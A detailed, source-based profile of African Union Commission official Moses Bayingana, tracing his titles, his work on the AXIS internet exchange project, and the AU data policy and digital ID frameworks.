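# Moses Bayingana: career at the African Union Commission

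## Moses Bayingana's posts at the African Union Commission

Moses Bayingana is an official of the African Union Commission (AUC), the secretariat of the African Union in Addis Ababa. He has worked on internet infrastructure and digital policy in its Department of Infrastructure and Energy. Documents from 2019 to 2024 list four titles for him there: manager of the African Internet Exchange System (AXIS) project, acting head of the Information Society Division (the department's digital unit), acting director of the department, and senior policy officer. The AXIS project helped countries set up sites where networks exchange traffic directly.

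None of these posts is a political office, and Bayingana has no vote on any policy. Officials at this level matter because ministers endorse texts that other people wrote. The foreign ministers of the African Union's 55 member states have little time together. Their July 2026 session, described in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), lasted two days and covered the continent's priorities as a whole. By the time a digital policy reaches such a meeting, AUC staff have drafted it and taken comments from partner agencies and national experts. The credits in these texts are collective, so it is hard to tell what any one official contributed.

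### The chain of command

An elected commissioner for infrastructure and energy leads the department. The commissioner answers to the chairperson of the AUC and, according to a copy of the job profile on MyJobMag, has one director as a direct report. Amani Abou-Zeid was commissioner when the AUC produced the policy texts in which Bayingana appears. Lerato Mataboge took the oath as commissioner on 13 March 2025 (allAfrica, 2025).

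The director is a staff member on a fixed-term contract. *Director, Infrastructure and Energy*, an undated AUC vacancy notice copied by Hot Nigerian Jobs, lists six direct and 22 indirect reports for the post. On paper, these 28 people cover energy, transport and digital matters for the whole continent. The director advises the commissioner, manages budget and personnel, and coordinates policy drafting in all three fields.

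The heads of division rank below the director. Great Rwanda Jobs' *Head of Division Information Society job at African Union* (2023), another copy of a vacancy notice, lists six direct reports and no indirect ones for the head of the Information Society Division. The duties range from telecommunications, radio spectrum and postal services to cybersecurity and internet domain names. The head also prepares and organises the meetings of the ministers' committee that examines digital policies, and so has considerable influence over what ministers see and when.

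Policy officers work under the head of division. The African Union Commission's *Senior Policy Officer for ICT* (2014), a vacancy notice, lists the post's duties as developing policies and regulatory frameworks, coordinating the implementation of technology plans, writing reports and helping to organise workshops. The post is graded P3, the head of division P5 and the director D1. In a division of about seven people, a senior policy officer is one step away from the person who prepares the ministers' meetings.

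Two of Bayingana's four titles are "acting" titles, meaning that he carried out the duties of the post without a permanent appointment to it. AU documents shorten "acting" to "Ag."

### From draft to endorsement

The acknowledgements in the AU Data Policy Framework, a set of continental guidelines on governing and sharing data, give an example of the stages a digital policy goes through. The African Union assigned the drafting to a task force under the commissioner's general guidance. Bayingana and Souhila Amazouz, a senior policy officer who coordinated the team, were its named members from the AUC. People from about a dozen other bodies contributed, including the World Bank, the African Development Bank, the European Union and GSMA, the mobile operators' association. GIZ, the German development agency, and the research institute Research ICT Africa gave financial and technical support.

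Experts from member states, regional economic communities and specialised AU institutions then commented on drafts at an online validation workshop and again at the fourth session of the Specialised Technical Committee on Communication and ICT (STC-CICT), a committee of ministers. According to the African Union's *The 5th Ordinary Session of the Specialized Technical Committee* (2023), the committee's remit includes developing common African digital strategies and frameworks for ICT policy. In the last stage, the Executive Council, the body of foreign ministers, endorsed the framework at its session of 2 and 3 February 2022. The Council also prepares decisions for the Assembly of heads of state and government.

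The AUC still works in much the same way. MEA Tech Watch's *AU Advances Continental Data Governance Frameworks to Accelerate Digital Single Market* (2025) describes a four-day workshop in Addis Ababa in December 2025 to validate three more data texts, which the AUC would then revise and submit to the AU's policy organs for adoption.

It is not entirely clear what endorsement obliges a government to do. The data framework reads as advice. Its purpose is to "guide" countries, its main list opens with "It is recommended that Member States", and it allows countries to move at different speeds according to their means. It also repeatedly calls for "domestication", meaning that each country has to turn the continental text into its own policies and laws. In the foreword to the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), Abou-Zeid urged governments to speed up "domestication", which suggests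 that the strategy did not already apply in national law.

The data framework's foreword uses firmer language. In it, Abou-Zeid wrote that African countries "agree to put in place the needed mechanisms and regulations" for data to flow across the continent. This is a political commitment that governments can hold one another to in later talks. The framework also recommends that states ratify the AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection if they have not done so. That convention is a treaty, and a state takes on its obligations by ratifying it, but the framework has no comparable step. The framework's wording does not settle whether an Executive Council decision has legal force of its own under AU rules.

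Endorsement has a more immediate effect inside the AUC because it gives staff a mandate for further work. The data framework recommended that the AUC and regional bodies develop a mechanism for cross-border data flows and a common scheme for categorising and sharing data. The December 2025 workshop considered drafts on both, nearly four years later.

### Titles and dates

The earliest mention found of Bayingana is from June 2014. *The AU-Western Africa Regional IXP and Regional Internet Carrier Workshop* (2014), a blog post, reports that he gave opening remarks for the AUC at a workshop in Abuja, Nigeria, attended by sixty people from ministries, regulators and companies. He spoke about AXIS, but the blog post does not give his job title. An African Union Commission presentation on AXIS credits a full-time project manager and a project officer with helping to keep the project's funds in order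 through three annual audits. No document found identifies Bayingana as the project manager before March 2019, though he may already have held the position.

That month two Nigerian news sites covered his visit to Lagos, where the AUC had been evaluating an internet exchange point it had supported with a grant. Kester Omu and ITREALMS's *AXIS* (2019) both called him project manager. The later titles come from official documents. One is a session page of the 2021 Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. The others are the acknowledgements of the data framework and of the African Union's *African Digital Compact* (2024), which sets out the continent's digital priorities.

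| Date of document | Title | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2014 | None given; speaks for the AUC | *The AU-Western Africa Regional IXP and Regional Internet Carrier Workshop*, blog post |
| 25 and 28 March 2019 | Project manager, AXIS | Press reports by Omu and ITREALMS |
| 8 December 2021 (date of session) | Acting director of infrastructure and energy | Speaker list, Internet Governance Forum |
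| February 2022 | Acting head, Information Society Division | Acknowledgements of the AU Data Policy Framework, African Union |
| July 2024 | Senior policy officer | Acknowledgements of the African Digital Compact, African Union |

The dates are those of the documents or events, not of appointments. No start or end date has been found for any of the four posts. The PIDA database, which tracks the AU's infrastructure programme, also lists Bayingana as a contact for an AUC project in Eswatini, without a title or date.

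Even the best-attested title doesn't quite fit the project's dates. LuxDev's *African Internet eXchange System (AXIS)*, a project page from Luxembourg's development agency, lists the implementation period as 6 May 2011 to 31 December 2018. The Lagos press reports came out almost three months later. Bayingana was speaking at the end of a technical evaluation, so he may have been finishing the project's business under his existing title.

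### The two acting titles

The documents from the winter of 2021–22 are not entirely consistent. Bayingana appears as acting director on the Internet Governance Forum's speaker list for 8 December 2021, and as acting head of division in a text dated two months later. But in the captions of *The African Union Open Forum 2021* (2021), a session on day 1 of the same forum, the moderator Adil Sulieman introduces Christian Mnoungou (the captioner's spelling, which may be wrong) as acting head of the Information Society Division. A mistake about the title seems unlikely, because Sulieman was himself on the AUC's digital staff by 2024 and Mnoungou went on to present the Commission's work.

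Most likely, Bayingana was acting head of the division while the task force drafted the data framework, then moved up to cover the director's post, leaving the division to Mnoungou. The acknowledgements would then give the title he held during the drafting. This fits the timing, since the AUC was already considering a draft of the framework in December 2021. But he could also have covered the director's post for a few weeks and returned to the division by February, or held both titles at once, with Mnoungou standing in for him at the division. Without a dated notice of appointment, there is no way to tell with confidence which of these happened.

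The forum page is also inconsistent about who took part in the session, which covered the AU's draft scheme for making one country's digital identity usable in another. The speaker list has seven names, with Bayingana's first. The written report further down the page lists five panellists, but not Bayingana or Johannes Wander, a GIZ adviser who was also on the speaker list. Mihret Woodmatas, an AUC colleague, gave the Commission's update.

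Speaker lists are written before an event and reports after it, so the report is better evidence of what happened. Bayingana was probably due to speak and did not. He may have been in the audience or online, but there is no evidence of this. The list is still reasonable evidence of his title, since an organiser would normally get that from the AUC.

Bayingana's move from acting director in 2021 to senior policy officer in 2024, two levels lower, was not necessarily a demotion. An acting title lapses when the permanent appointee arrives, and by July 2024 both of his acting posts had been filled permanently, with Kamugisha Kazaura as director and Waleed Hamdi as head of the Information Society Division. Senior policy officer may well have been Bayingana's permanent post, although his title before the acting appointments is not documented beyond AXIS.

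### Who else ran the division

Moctar Yedaly headed the division for years before a staff member became acting head. TelecomLead's *Internet Society to support African Union through community mobilization* quoted him as head in 2012, on AXIS, and the Internet Society's *Building cross-border Internet interconnection in the Eastern Africa Region* (2014) records him closing a workshop as head of the division. A PIDA profile written shortly before January 2020 credits him with launching a large programme on digital regulation and coordinating the preparation of the cybersecurity convention. The date he left is not established.

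Acting heads, including Bayingana and Mnoungou, then filled the post. The AUC was still advertising for a permanent head in April 2023, with applications closing on the 24th, more than a year after the data framework came out. Hamdi had the job by July 2024 and was still in it that December, when he spoke at the session that Digital Watch's *Open Forum #8 African Union Open Forum 2024* (2024) summarises. The division again appeared to have no permanent head in December 2025, when Amazouz, Bayingana's colleague on the data task force, opened that month's workshop as "Officer in Charge".

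The division was small and its top post stayed vacant for long periods, so few people were available to serve as acting head. Bayingana's selection suggests that his superiors trusted him to run the division, but it is weaker evidence that they planned to promote him. It is not known whether he applied for the permanent job in 2023.

Searches of AU releases, event programmes and speaker profiles found no reliable information on Bayingana's education, his work before the AUC or his position in 2025 and 2026. His last dated title is the one from July 2024. Amazouz was running the division in December 2025, and Kazaura (2026), in *Opening Remarks (Expert Session)*, addressed a meeting of transport and energy experts in Johannesburg as director on 27 April 2026, so Bayingana held neither post on those dates. Bayingana may still be a policy officer in Addis Ababa, or he may have left the Commission.

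## Managing the African Internet Exchange System project

By March 2019, Bayingana was managing the AXIS project, which dealt with local African internet traffic being routed through other continents. Data sent between two people in the same city often had to take this route because their internet providers had no closer connection.

### How an exchange point works

Suppose a customer of one Lagos internet provider sends a file to a customer of another, and the two providers have no local link. The first provider hands the file to an international carrier, which it pays for access to the rest of the internet. The carrier sends the file through a submarine cable to a city such as London and passes it to the second provider's carrier, which brings it back to Lagos. Both providers pay for the trip, and a cable fault thousands of kilometres away can cut off customers in the same city from each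 other.

An internet exchange point (IXP) removes the detour. It is usually a room in a data centre with a switch, a device that passes data between the networks plugged into it. Each provider runs one line to the switch, and its equipment sends the other members' equipment a list of the addresses it can reach. Traffic between members then passes through the switch. Sixty networks need only 60 lines this way, compared with 1,770 if every pair were linked directly. Members do not normally bill each other for traffic, but they pay the exchange. EconoTimes' *Nigeria's Internet Exchanges Reach 97% of Active Networks* (2026) lists the Nigerian exchange's charges as ₦250,000 to join and ₦65,000 a quarter, plus monthly port fees.

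A rough calculation shows how much delay a local internet exchange can save. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms). London is about 5,000 km from Lagos, so a message between neighbours in Lagos that goes through London travels about 10,000 km and takes 50 ms, not counting equipment delays. The reply takes another 50 ms. Through a local exchange, each trip takes about 1 ms. If a web page needs ten round trips in a row, the user waits about one second when the traffic goes through London and about 0.02 seconds when it stays local.

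The African Union Commission's slides *The African Internet Exchange System (AXIS) Project* (2016) report that once the countries had exchanges, the average delay fell from more than 300 ms to 2 ms in Namibia and from 60–100 ms to 1–2 ms in Gambia. If the traffic went through London, distance would account for only about 170 ms of Namibia's earlier delay, so indirect routes or overloaded links probably added the rest.

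An exchange does not help traffic to a website hosted in Europe unless someone puts a copy of the site nearby. Its effect on consumer prices is also indirect. In *How Local Peering Is Strengthening Africa's Internet*, De Vasconcelos Aguiar (2026) names local traffic exchange as one of several influences on affordability, along with competition, currency movements and the cost of international links.

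### Funding and phases

AXIS began as one of eleven projects in an African action plan on the knowledge economy, which the Executive Council endorsed. The EU-Africa Infrastructure Trust Fund contributed EUR 5.1 million to the project and the government of Luxembourg EUR 300,000, according to LuxDev. The AUC signed an agreement with LuxDev on 6 May 2011 and took full responsibility for carrying out the work.

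The financiers approved the project for 36 months, but it ran for 92. Much of the early delay arose inside the AUC. LuxDev's *Mid-Term Evaluation AFR/820 African Internet Exchange System/EU-Africa Infrastructure Trust Fund* (2017) records that the first funds arrived in October 2011, but the AUC did not recruit a project officer until May 2012 and held the first workshop, in Burkina Faso, that September.

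In the first phase the AUC hired the Internet Society, an international non-profit organisation, to run 60 workshops, two in each of 30 countries. The Internet Society (2012) also contributed its own resources. At the first workshop, providers and officials discussed whether they wanted an exchange and formed a committee to settle its name, location and constitution. This was difficult because the members of an exchange are competitors who have to agree on a shared site and rules. The second workshop taught engineers how to connect to an exchange and run it. Where a country seemed ready, AXIS also supplied the equipment. LuxDev's evaluators considered the World Bank's help in paying for it "key to the project".

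The second phase was about traffic between countries. Under a contract it announced in February 2014 (Internet Society, 2014), the Internet Society held workshops in each of the AU's five regions. Bayingana gave opening remarks at the West African workshop in Abuja in June 2014. The AUC then offered grants to existing exchanges that wanted to become regional. It defined a regional exchange as one where traffic is exchanged by at least two countries other than the host. For example, an exchange in Lagos would become regional when Ghanaian and Beninese networks exchanged traffic there.

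The AUC set aside USD 1.75 million for these grants. For the last round, the African Union Commission's *Request for Application Proposals for Internet Exchange Points* (2016) allowed USD 100,000 to 200,000 per exchange for twelve months of work. An applicant needed at least three member networks and a letter from its ministry. It could spend the money on equipment, links with other exchanges in the region, and time with a large exchange to learn how one operates. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, posted a notice of this round on its website, also titled *Request for Application Proposals for Internet Exchange Points* (2016), which lists Bayingana's e-mail address among the contacts for applicants. He was therefore handling AXIS business by February 2016, although the notice gives him no title.

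By the end of 2016, eight exchanges in Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Zimbabwe, Congo, Gabon, Egypt and Nigeria had won grants. The Kenyan grant helped pay for a hub where mobile operators pool their roaming traffic. The AUC called it the first such hub in Africa.

The AUC planned to foster five regional and three continental internet carriers, companies that would carry traffic between African countries, but it could not identify any candidates and dropped this part of the plan.

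### Results and what caused them

The African Union Commission's brochure *The African Internet Exchange System (AXIS) Project* (2016) states that by December 2016 the Commission had awarded certificates to 553 people trained in setting up and running exchanges. It also states that the number of member states with an exchange had risen from 18 to 32 through the project's support. A March 2019 figure of 35 countries appears in *The Internet Exchange Point of Nigeria becomes a Regional Internet Exchange* (2019), a statement from IXPN, the Nigerian grant holder. Omu attributed that figure to Bayingana.

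Other counts from that year are lower. AFIX (2019), the association of African exchange operators, counted 42 exchanges in 30 countries on 2 April, days after the Lagos visit. The Internet Society's slides *The Road to AfPIF 10*, made for an industry forum later in 2019, give 45 exchanges in 33 countries. Some of the gap may come from exchanges that existed but hardly operated. According to the same slides, Africa had more than twenty exchanges "on paper" around 2008, but the organisers could not find the managers. The total has grown slowly since 2019. *Africa's Internet Revolution* (Ekpeke, 2024) cites an AFIX count of about 56 exchanges in 36 countries, and Intelligent CIO Africa's *Why growth of Internet Exchange Points is so important for Africa* gives 57 active exchanges in 36 countries for 2025.

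| Date | Countries with an exchange | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Before AXIS | 18 | African Union Commission |
| February 2016 | 31 | African Union Commission |
| December 2016 | 32 | African Union Commission |
| March 2019 | 35 | IXPN |
| April 2019 | 30 | AFIX |
| Later in 2019 | 33 | Internet Society |
| August 2024 | 36 | Ekpeke, citing AFIX |
| 2025 | 36 | Intelligent CIO Africa |

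The AUC credited AXIS with the entire rise. The Internet Society (2017) put its own "sustained efforts" first and named AXIS as one of several partners, along with PCH, a non-profit group that supports exchanges, and AfriNIC, Africa's registry of internet addresses. The partners also disagreed on which exchanges the project had produced. A June 2016 article on the Africa Peering and Interconnection Forum's website credits the workshops with ten, while the AUC's list has four more, in Benin, Burkina Faso, Congo and Côte d'Ivoire.

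Growth before and after the project gives a rough idea of what would have happened without it. Dawit Bekele, the Internet Society's Africa director, said in the forum's article that less than a quarter of African countries had exchanges in 2008, or 13 at most. Eighteen countries had one before AXIS, so at least five had gained one in about four years. Between the first workshop and early 2019, another 12 to 17 countries gained one, or roughly two a year, depending on whose count is right. From 2019 to 2024, by AFIX's count, the pace returned to about one a year.

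If the earlier pace had continued, about eight countries would have gained an exchange during the project anyway, which leaves between four and nine that could be credited to AXIS and its partners together. This estimate is crude. New submarine cables were reaching Africa in the same years and encouraged the growth of exchanges, so some of the additional ones may not be due to AXIS. But AXIS worked in countries that had not managed to start an exchange by themselves, where the earlier pace might not have lasted. The project seems to have sped up a change already under way, and the AUC's figures seem to overstate its share.

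### The evaluation

The only evaluation found is LuxDev's mid-term evaluation, which two experts carried out between December 2016 and March 2017. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 6 (failure), they gave the project 2 for relevance, 3 for both effectiveness and efficiency, and 4 for sustainability. They counted 14 new national exchanges, while the plan was for 30. They also estimated that the project had about USD 2.1 million left at the end of 2016, roughly two-fifths of what it had received.

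The evaluators' most damaging finding was that work on tracking the project's results had lapsed. This happened after the AUC dropped a planned system for monitoring traffic at the exchanges in real time so that it could pay for equipment. The evaluators thought the project had therefore lost the chance to claim the benefits it had delivered.

Published figures for the project's savings in Namibia conflict. The AUC's slides put the savings at nearly USD 2 million in the first year, and its brochure at USD 1.8 million, but the page for PIDA's *Namibia IXP*, which lists Bayingana as a contact, gives USD 196,688.80 since 2014. Ten times that amount is USD 1,966,888, or nearly two million, so one of the sources probably misplaced a decimal point. Nothing published shows which figure is right, and an apparent tenfold error in the project's best-known success is a good reason to treat its other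 savings figures with caution.

The evaluators praised the determination of the project management unit. They criticised the lack of monthly or quarterly reviews between the AUC and LuxDev, and thought the shift of money from infrastructure to regulation and university courses should have been openly debated. Bayingana worked on AXIS in this period, but no document shows him as its manager before 2019, so neither the praise nor the criticism can safely be attributed to him.

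The low mark for sustainability looks justified in at least one case. The evaluators wanted health checks on all 14 new exchanges because some might "stagnate or collapse". De Vasconcelos Aguiar reports that Madagascar, which got the fourteenth, has since had to revive its main exchange. Benin, also on the AUC's list, finished a new exchange with four members at the end of 2024, which may mean the first had declined. The outcome is better in Burkina Faso, where 80% of networks now belong to an exchange or are customers of a member.

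Africa still has only 6.7% of the world's internet exchanges, according to *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025). Traffic is also concentrated in a few places. NAPAfrica, the exchange run by the South African data-centre company Teraco, connects more than 690 networks and carries over seven terabits per second (Teraco, 2026). South Africa had exchanges as early as 1996, so AXIS deserves little credit for the traffic there.

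### The Nigerian regional exchange

Nigeria also had an exchange well before AXIS. The Internet Exchange Point of Nigeria (IXPN) was founded as a neutral non-profit in 2006 or 2007, depending on the account, with help from the country's telecoms regulator. By March 2019 it had eight sites, four of them in Lagos, and more than 60 connected networks, according to ITREALMS's *Courtesy of AU* (2019).

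IXPN and the Nigerian press date its AXIS grant to 2016, after a call for proposals. The award was apparently earlier, because AUC slides from February 2016 already list Nigeria among the winners of the first two calls. The third call, which closed on 25 March 2016, was for money left over, and its text gives the sum already granted in Western Africa as USD 199,350. Nigeria was the only West African winner on the list, so this was presumably IXPN's grant, and it was almost the maximum. The contract or the first payment could date from 2016, since LuxDev's evaluators found that grant winners had trouble obtaining the bank guarantees they needed.

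AXIS's steering committee visited IXPN's Abuja site in July 2016, and LuxDev's evaluators met the exchange's managing director in Lagos some months later. The AUC's technical evaluation of the exchange ended in March 2019, when Bayingana appeared at a press conference in Lagos with IXPN's chief executive, Muhammed Rudman. There is no explanation in the sources for why this work continued after the project officially closed in December 2018, and no report of the technical evaluation's findings has been found.

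In Lagos, Bayingana argued that handling African traffic through regional exchanges would save networks the fees they pay overseas carriers and give users faster service. "Africa has been paying overseas carriers to exchange intra-continental traffic on our behalf," he said, calling this costly and inefficient. He added that connecting to a regional exchange improves access to local content because the traffic stays in the region.

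These were the AUC's standard arguments. Moctar Yedaly, then head of the Information Society Division, had said almost the same in August 2012, when he estimated that Africa paid more than USD 600 million a year for such traffic. He attributed the figure to an unnamed "independent analysis", and Bayingana did not repeat the figure in the press reports from Lagos. Nearly identical sentences appear in the 2016 call for proposals and in a speech by Elham Ibrahim, then commissioner, in the AUC's *Launch of AU Support towards the Rwanda Internet Exchange Point*. Bayingana's words therefore show the AUC's position well, but they are weak evidence of what he himself thought.

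The argument about cost is sound for traffic within one country. EconoTimes cites a 2020 Internet Society study that put Nigerian operators' savings through IXPN at USD 40 million a year. Between countries, the argument depends on the price of cross-border lines, which an exchange cannot supply. A network in Accra saves money by meeting a Nigerian one in Lagos only if a line between the two cities costs less than sending the same traffic through Europe. LuxDev's evaluators found that missing cross-border links and regulatory barriers were holding back the regional plans. The AUC responded to the regulatory barriers by paying for regional rules on interconnection, and Central African states had endorsed theirs by 2017.

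The point about content is weaker, because an exchange shortens the route to content already in the region, and the AUC conceded in its own brochure that most of Africa's content was hosted elsewhere. The AUC proposed that any successor to AXIS should work on bringing it back. That work is still unfinished in Nigeria. Internet Society Pulse's *Nigeria IXP Tracker* (2026) shows that 97% of the country's active networks could exchange traffic locally in July 2026, but only 23% of its 1,000 most-visited websites were available from a server inside the country. The 23% counts sites, not traffic, so a few very popular sites served locally could still account for much of what Nigerians watch and read.

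It is unclear whether IXPN ever met the AUC's definition of a regional exchange. The 2019 reports give no figure for traffic between other countries, and Rudman said IXPN would now seek alliances with foreign exchanges and carriers. Only IXPN's domestic growth can be documented. Its main Lagos exchange had 118 members in July 2026, and EconoTimes' *Digital Realty Reports IXPN Peak Traffic Above 2 Tbps by March 2026* (2026) cites a data-centre company's figure of more than two terabits per second for IXPN's peak domestic traffic, double the April 2025 level.

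## Acting head of division: the data policy and digital identity frameworks

By the middle of 2021, Bayingana was acting head of the Information Society Division. The AUC was then preparing two continental texts on the legal side of moving data across borders, the AU Data Policy Framework and the AU Interoperability Framework for Digital ID.

### What the data framework recommends

Some Kenyan lenders use mobile-money records to decide who gets credit, which the African Union cites in the data framework as an example of creating value from data. Suppose one of these lenders opens a branch in a neighbouring country and wants to send its new customers' records to its computers in Nairobi. That country may require each customer's consent or a regulator's permit, or it may have no law on the matter. According to the *AU Interoperability Framework for Digital ID* (2022), 28 African countries,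 about half of the continent, had a data protection law.

The data framework's main economic argument is that most national markets are too small to support data businesses by themselves, so countries should align their laws to create a larger market. Small African firms, unlike global platforms, usually cannot afford lawyers in every country. The framework also describes African states as "standard takers" that have largely followed rules made elsewhere, and argues that they would have more influence as a group.

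The framework covers industrial, public and other non-personal data as well as personal data. It points out that many people can use the same data without using it up, so withholding useful data deprives others of its benefits. It therefore combines two sets of principles. For personal data, organisations should have consent or another legitimate basis, collect only what they need, state their purpose and keep to it, and protect what they hold. For data systems as a whole, the principles include access, interoperability (different systems working together), quality and non-discrimination.

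Based on these principles, it recommends that each country pass a data protection law and fund an independent regulator to enforce it. One of the regulator's first tasks should be to sort data into categories, since rainfall records and medical records need different rules. People should be able to move their data between providers, which would, for example, help gig workers change platforms. Governments should also publish more of their own data in open formats and revise competition, trade and tax laws that conflict with one another.

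The list for the AUC and regional bodies includes the mechanism for cross-border flows, the common categories, a continental body to oversee transfers of personal data, technical help for governments, an annual forum on data innovation and an implementation plan.

The hardest problem is reconciling free movement of data with national control. The data policy framework calls for data to move "as freely as possible" while states keep their sovereignty and their power to regulate, but it does not settle which takes priority when the two conflict. The digital ID framework leans towards control, defining data sovereignty to mean that a state's identity data must stay in facilities the state owns or controls, under its own law. Taken literally, this would stop a foreign bank from keeping a copy of a customer's ID details, which banks normally have to do.

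### Who made the data framework

In February 2020, the Executive Council endorsed the AU's Digital Transformation Strategy for 2020 to 2030 and asked for a data policy to be ready for the ministers' meeting in 2021. The AUC hired Research ICT Africa for the work, with funding from GIZ.

The framework's acknowledgements thank the institute for "financial and technical support", which probably understates its role. Research ICT Africa's *Online consultation* (2021) says that the AUC had commissioned the institute to draft the framework, and that the final document would go to the AUC's task force and then to the ministers. The task force that included Bayingana and Souhila Amazouz may therefore have done more directing and reviewing than writing.

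The institute held a public workshop on 29 July 2021, asked for written comments on an outline by 2 August, and planned a second workshop on 22 August to validate the full draft. Vellum's *Data Policy Framework for Africa* (2021), an account of the July workshop, reports that the text would not be a model law or create obligations for states. The framework was therefore planned as advisory from an early stage, not made so later as a concession to governments.

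Amazouz ran the AUC's side of this process. Her e-mail inviting people to the workshop survives because a colleague forwarded it to a Kenyan mailing list. *Continental Data Policy Framework consultation workshop, July 29th* (Ndung'u, 2021) reproduces the e-mail, in which Amazouz explains why the AUC hired the institute and asks recipients to register and send comments. This fits her title of team coordinator in the acknowledgements.

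Bayingana's role in the data framework is much less well documented than Amazouz's. The acknowledgements list him first on the task force, as acting head of the division, so he was probably her supervisor for this work. No document found shows him drafting any of the framework, chairing a session on it or speaking about it in public, so it would be wrong to call him its author.

### The ministers' review

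The ministers' committee considered both drafts by video on 27 October 2021. According to the African Union's *Report of the 4th Ordinary Session of the STC on Communication* (2022), 37 member states took part, and the organisers skipped the opening ceremony to focus on reaching a quorum. The ministers praised the AUC's work but did not approve either text. They gave member states one month to comment and told the AUC to circulate the drafts again.

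They also asked governments to set up national working groups on data policy and digital ID, and to turn both frameworks into national policy after adoption. As acting head of division, Bayingana would normally have been responsible for preparing the meeting, but the only AUC official named in the account of the ministers' session is Commissioner Abou-Zeid.

The Executive Council endorsed both frameworks in a single paragraph of its February 2022 *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees*, "following feedback received from Member States". Near the top of the same document, the Council stressed that the decisions below should have no financial, legal or structural implications for the African Union. This restriction applied to a large batch of texts on subjects from railways to seeds, and it concerned the AU itself, so it did not determine member states' obligations.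 In practice, it meant that the endorsement brought the AUC no new budget or staff. The experts who met before the ministers had already listed limited resources among the obstacles to carrying out the Digital Transformation Strategy.

### How the digital ID scheme would work

About half of the estimated one billion people without basic identity documents live in Africa. People who have a national ID often cannot use it far from home. The African Union reports that 85% of African countries have an ID system with an electronic database, but that most checks still consist of someone looking at a card. A bank clerk in Nairobi has no easy way to tell whether a Nigerian card is genuine.

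Under the framework, each country would keep its own ID system rather than adopt a single African ID. It would also issue an additional credential in a common format, the interoperable digital credential for identity (IDC-ID). One of the framework's diagrams shows a Nigerian ID holder presenting such a credential to a bank in Kenya.

Nigeria's identity authority, or another body it appoints, issues the credential using the trader's entry in the national register. The credential contains her details, the issuer's name, the date of issue and a digital signature. The issuer creates the signature with a secret number called a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes even one letter of her name, the check fails. She might carry the credential on a phone, on a smartcard or as a barcode on paper, depending on what Nigeria offers.

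The bank is the verifier. It obtains Nigeria's public key, checks the signature and confirms that Nigeria has not cancelled the credential. This proves that the credential is genuine, but a thief could be holding it, so the bank also needs to connect it to the person at the counter with a photograph, a PIN or a fingerprint.

The framework calls for a "minimum dataset" that is enough for most common transactions. It gives name and date of birth as examples but leaves the full list for a later phase. A holder should also be able to reveal only part of the credential. A shop selling alcohol, for instance, needs only a yes or no on whether a customer is over 18, while a bank would need more because anti-money-laundering rules require it to identify its customers. Under the framework's privacy rule, the issuing authority should not learn which services people use with their credentials.

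It leaves open three ways of authenticating the holder, and countries may use more than one:

- **Digital wallets.** The trader keeps the credential in an app and shares it by QR code, Bluetooth or upload. The bank checks it against a decentralised registry of public keys.
- **A continental federation.** She uses her credential once to register with a provider, such as a bank or telecoms company, and then logs in to services in any participating country through a shared exchange.
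- **Signed credentials.** The bank scans a code and checks it with a key from a continental directory. A separate service in her home country supplies her photograph.

The choice affects both privacy and access. In a federation, every login passes through the exchange, so its operator could build up a record of them. Signed credentials can be printed on paper, which suits people without smartphones, but each request for a photograph would reveal to a service in Nigeria that someone was checking the trader's identity. Printing the photograph on a card avoids this and works offline, but costs more. The wallet protects her privacy best if it is well designed, but it depends most on her having a suitable device.

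Even if the technical check succeeded, the Kenyan bank would not have to accept her. The framework states that interoperability does not guarantee mutual recognition, which is a legal matter, and it does not cover agreements on liability between states. If the bank lent money based on a credential that Nigeria had issued in error, the framework would not determine who bears the loss.

East African experience suggests that legal agreement may matter more than technology. Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda began accepting one another's national ID cards as travel documents in 2014, years before anyone proposed a common African credential. Their talks on extending this to online services had produced no results when the AU framework came out.

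### Bayingana's statement at the consultation

The only report found of Bayingana speaking about either framework is *AU holds consultation on continental digital ID interoperability framework*, an undated article from the civil society project CADE about a public workshop on the digital ID draft. He explained there that the AUC would compile the contributions and present them to member states for consideration. The article calls him "head" of the Information Society Division, not "acting head".

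The workshop almost certainly took place on 28 July 2021. Research ICT Africa's *Help the African Union Commission develop a digital ID framework* (2021), a notice published two days earlier, invited the public to an AUC workshop on the same draft on 28 July. Mihret Woodmatas, who gave the AUC's update at the Internet Governance Forum that December, also said that the AUC had received comments from civil society and academics in July, according to the session transcript, IGF's *One size fits none* (2021). The session page (IGF, 2021) lists Bayingana as an organiser and Woodmatas as a speaker, so his absence from the panel was probably planned.

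It is harder to tell whether the AUC did what he described. Member states received the draft again after October, and Woodmatas said the public comments had been incorporated into it. But the account of the ministers' discussion does not mention those comments, and no published collation of them has been found. Members of the public at the workshop had no simple way to see which of their points reached governments.

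CADE records two of those points. Participants worried that people would lose out if their country's ID system was poor, and they recommended linking the framework to human rights instruments such as the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty.

The final text deals with the Charter briefly, in a footnote to one of its ten guiding principles, respect for human rights. The framework also suggests that states may need an independent supervisory body to handle complaints from credential holders about data breaches, identity fraud and bad practice. Such a body would probably help people with grievances more than the footnote does.

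The framework is weaker on exclusion. It acknowledges that people left out of a national ID system will also be left out of the new scheme, because the credential depends on the national register. It urges states to give everyone in their territory access to legal identification, and says participants "will need to agree" on other ways for excluded people to get a credential, but it does not describe any. Its table of challenges proposes to address exclusion by applying the framework's own principles and strengthening security and data protection law, neither of which would get unregistered people onto a register.

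There is a case for leaving this to governments, since only a state can register its population and the AUC cannot run 55 ID offices. But making digital ID more useful may also make life harder for people without one, as more services come to expect it. Biometric Update's *African digital ID systems need better governance by stronger independent bodies* describes a study of ten African countries in which the UK's Institute of Development Studies found that biometric ID systems were preventing millions of people from receiving essential services.

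### Endorsement and publication

The Executive Council's decision and the cover of the African Union's digital ID framework both indicate that the framework was adopted in February 2022. Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Interoperability Framework for Digital ID*, an entry in an online policy tracker, gives the adoption date as 11 December 2023. That is the date on *AU Interoperability Framework for Digital ID* (2023), the web page where the AU posted the document. The entry does not name a meeting or decision, so its date seems to be that of the posting, not the adoption.

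| Date | Data Policy Framework | Digital ID framework |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Public workshop on the 29th | Public workshop on the 28th (probable date of Bayingana's statement) |
| 27 October 2021 | Ministers review the draft | Ministers review the draft |
| 2–3 February 2022 | Executive Council endorses it | Executive Council endorses it |
| 28 July 2022 | AU posts the text online | |
| 11 December 2023 | | AU posts the text online |

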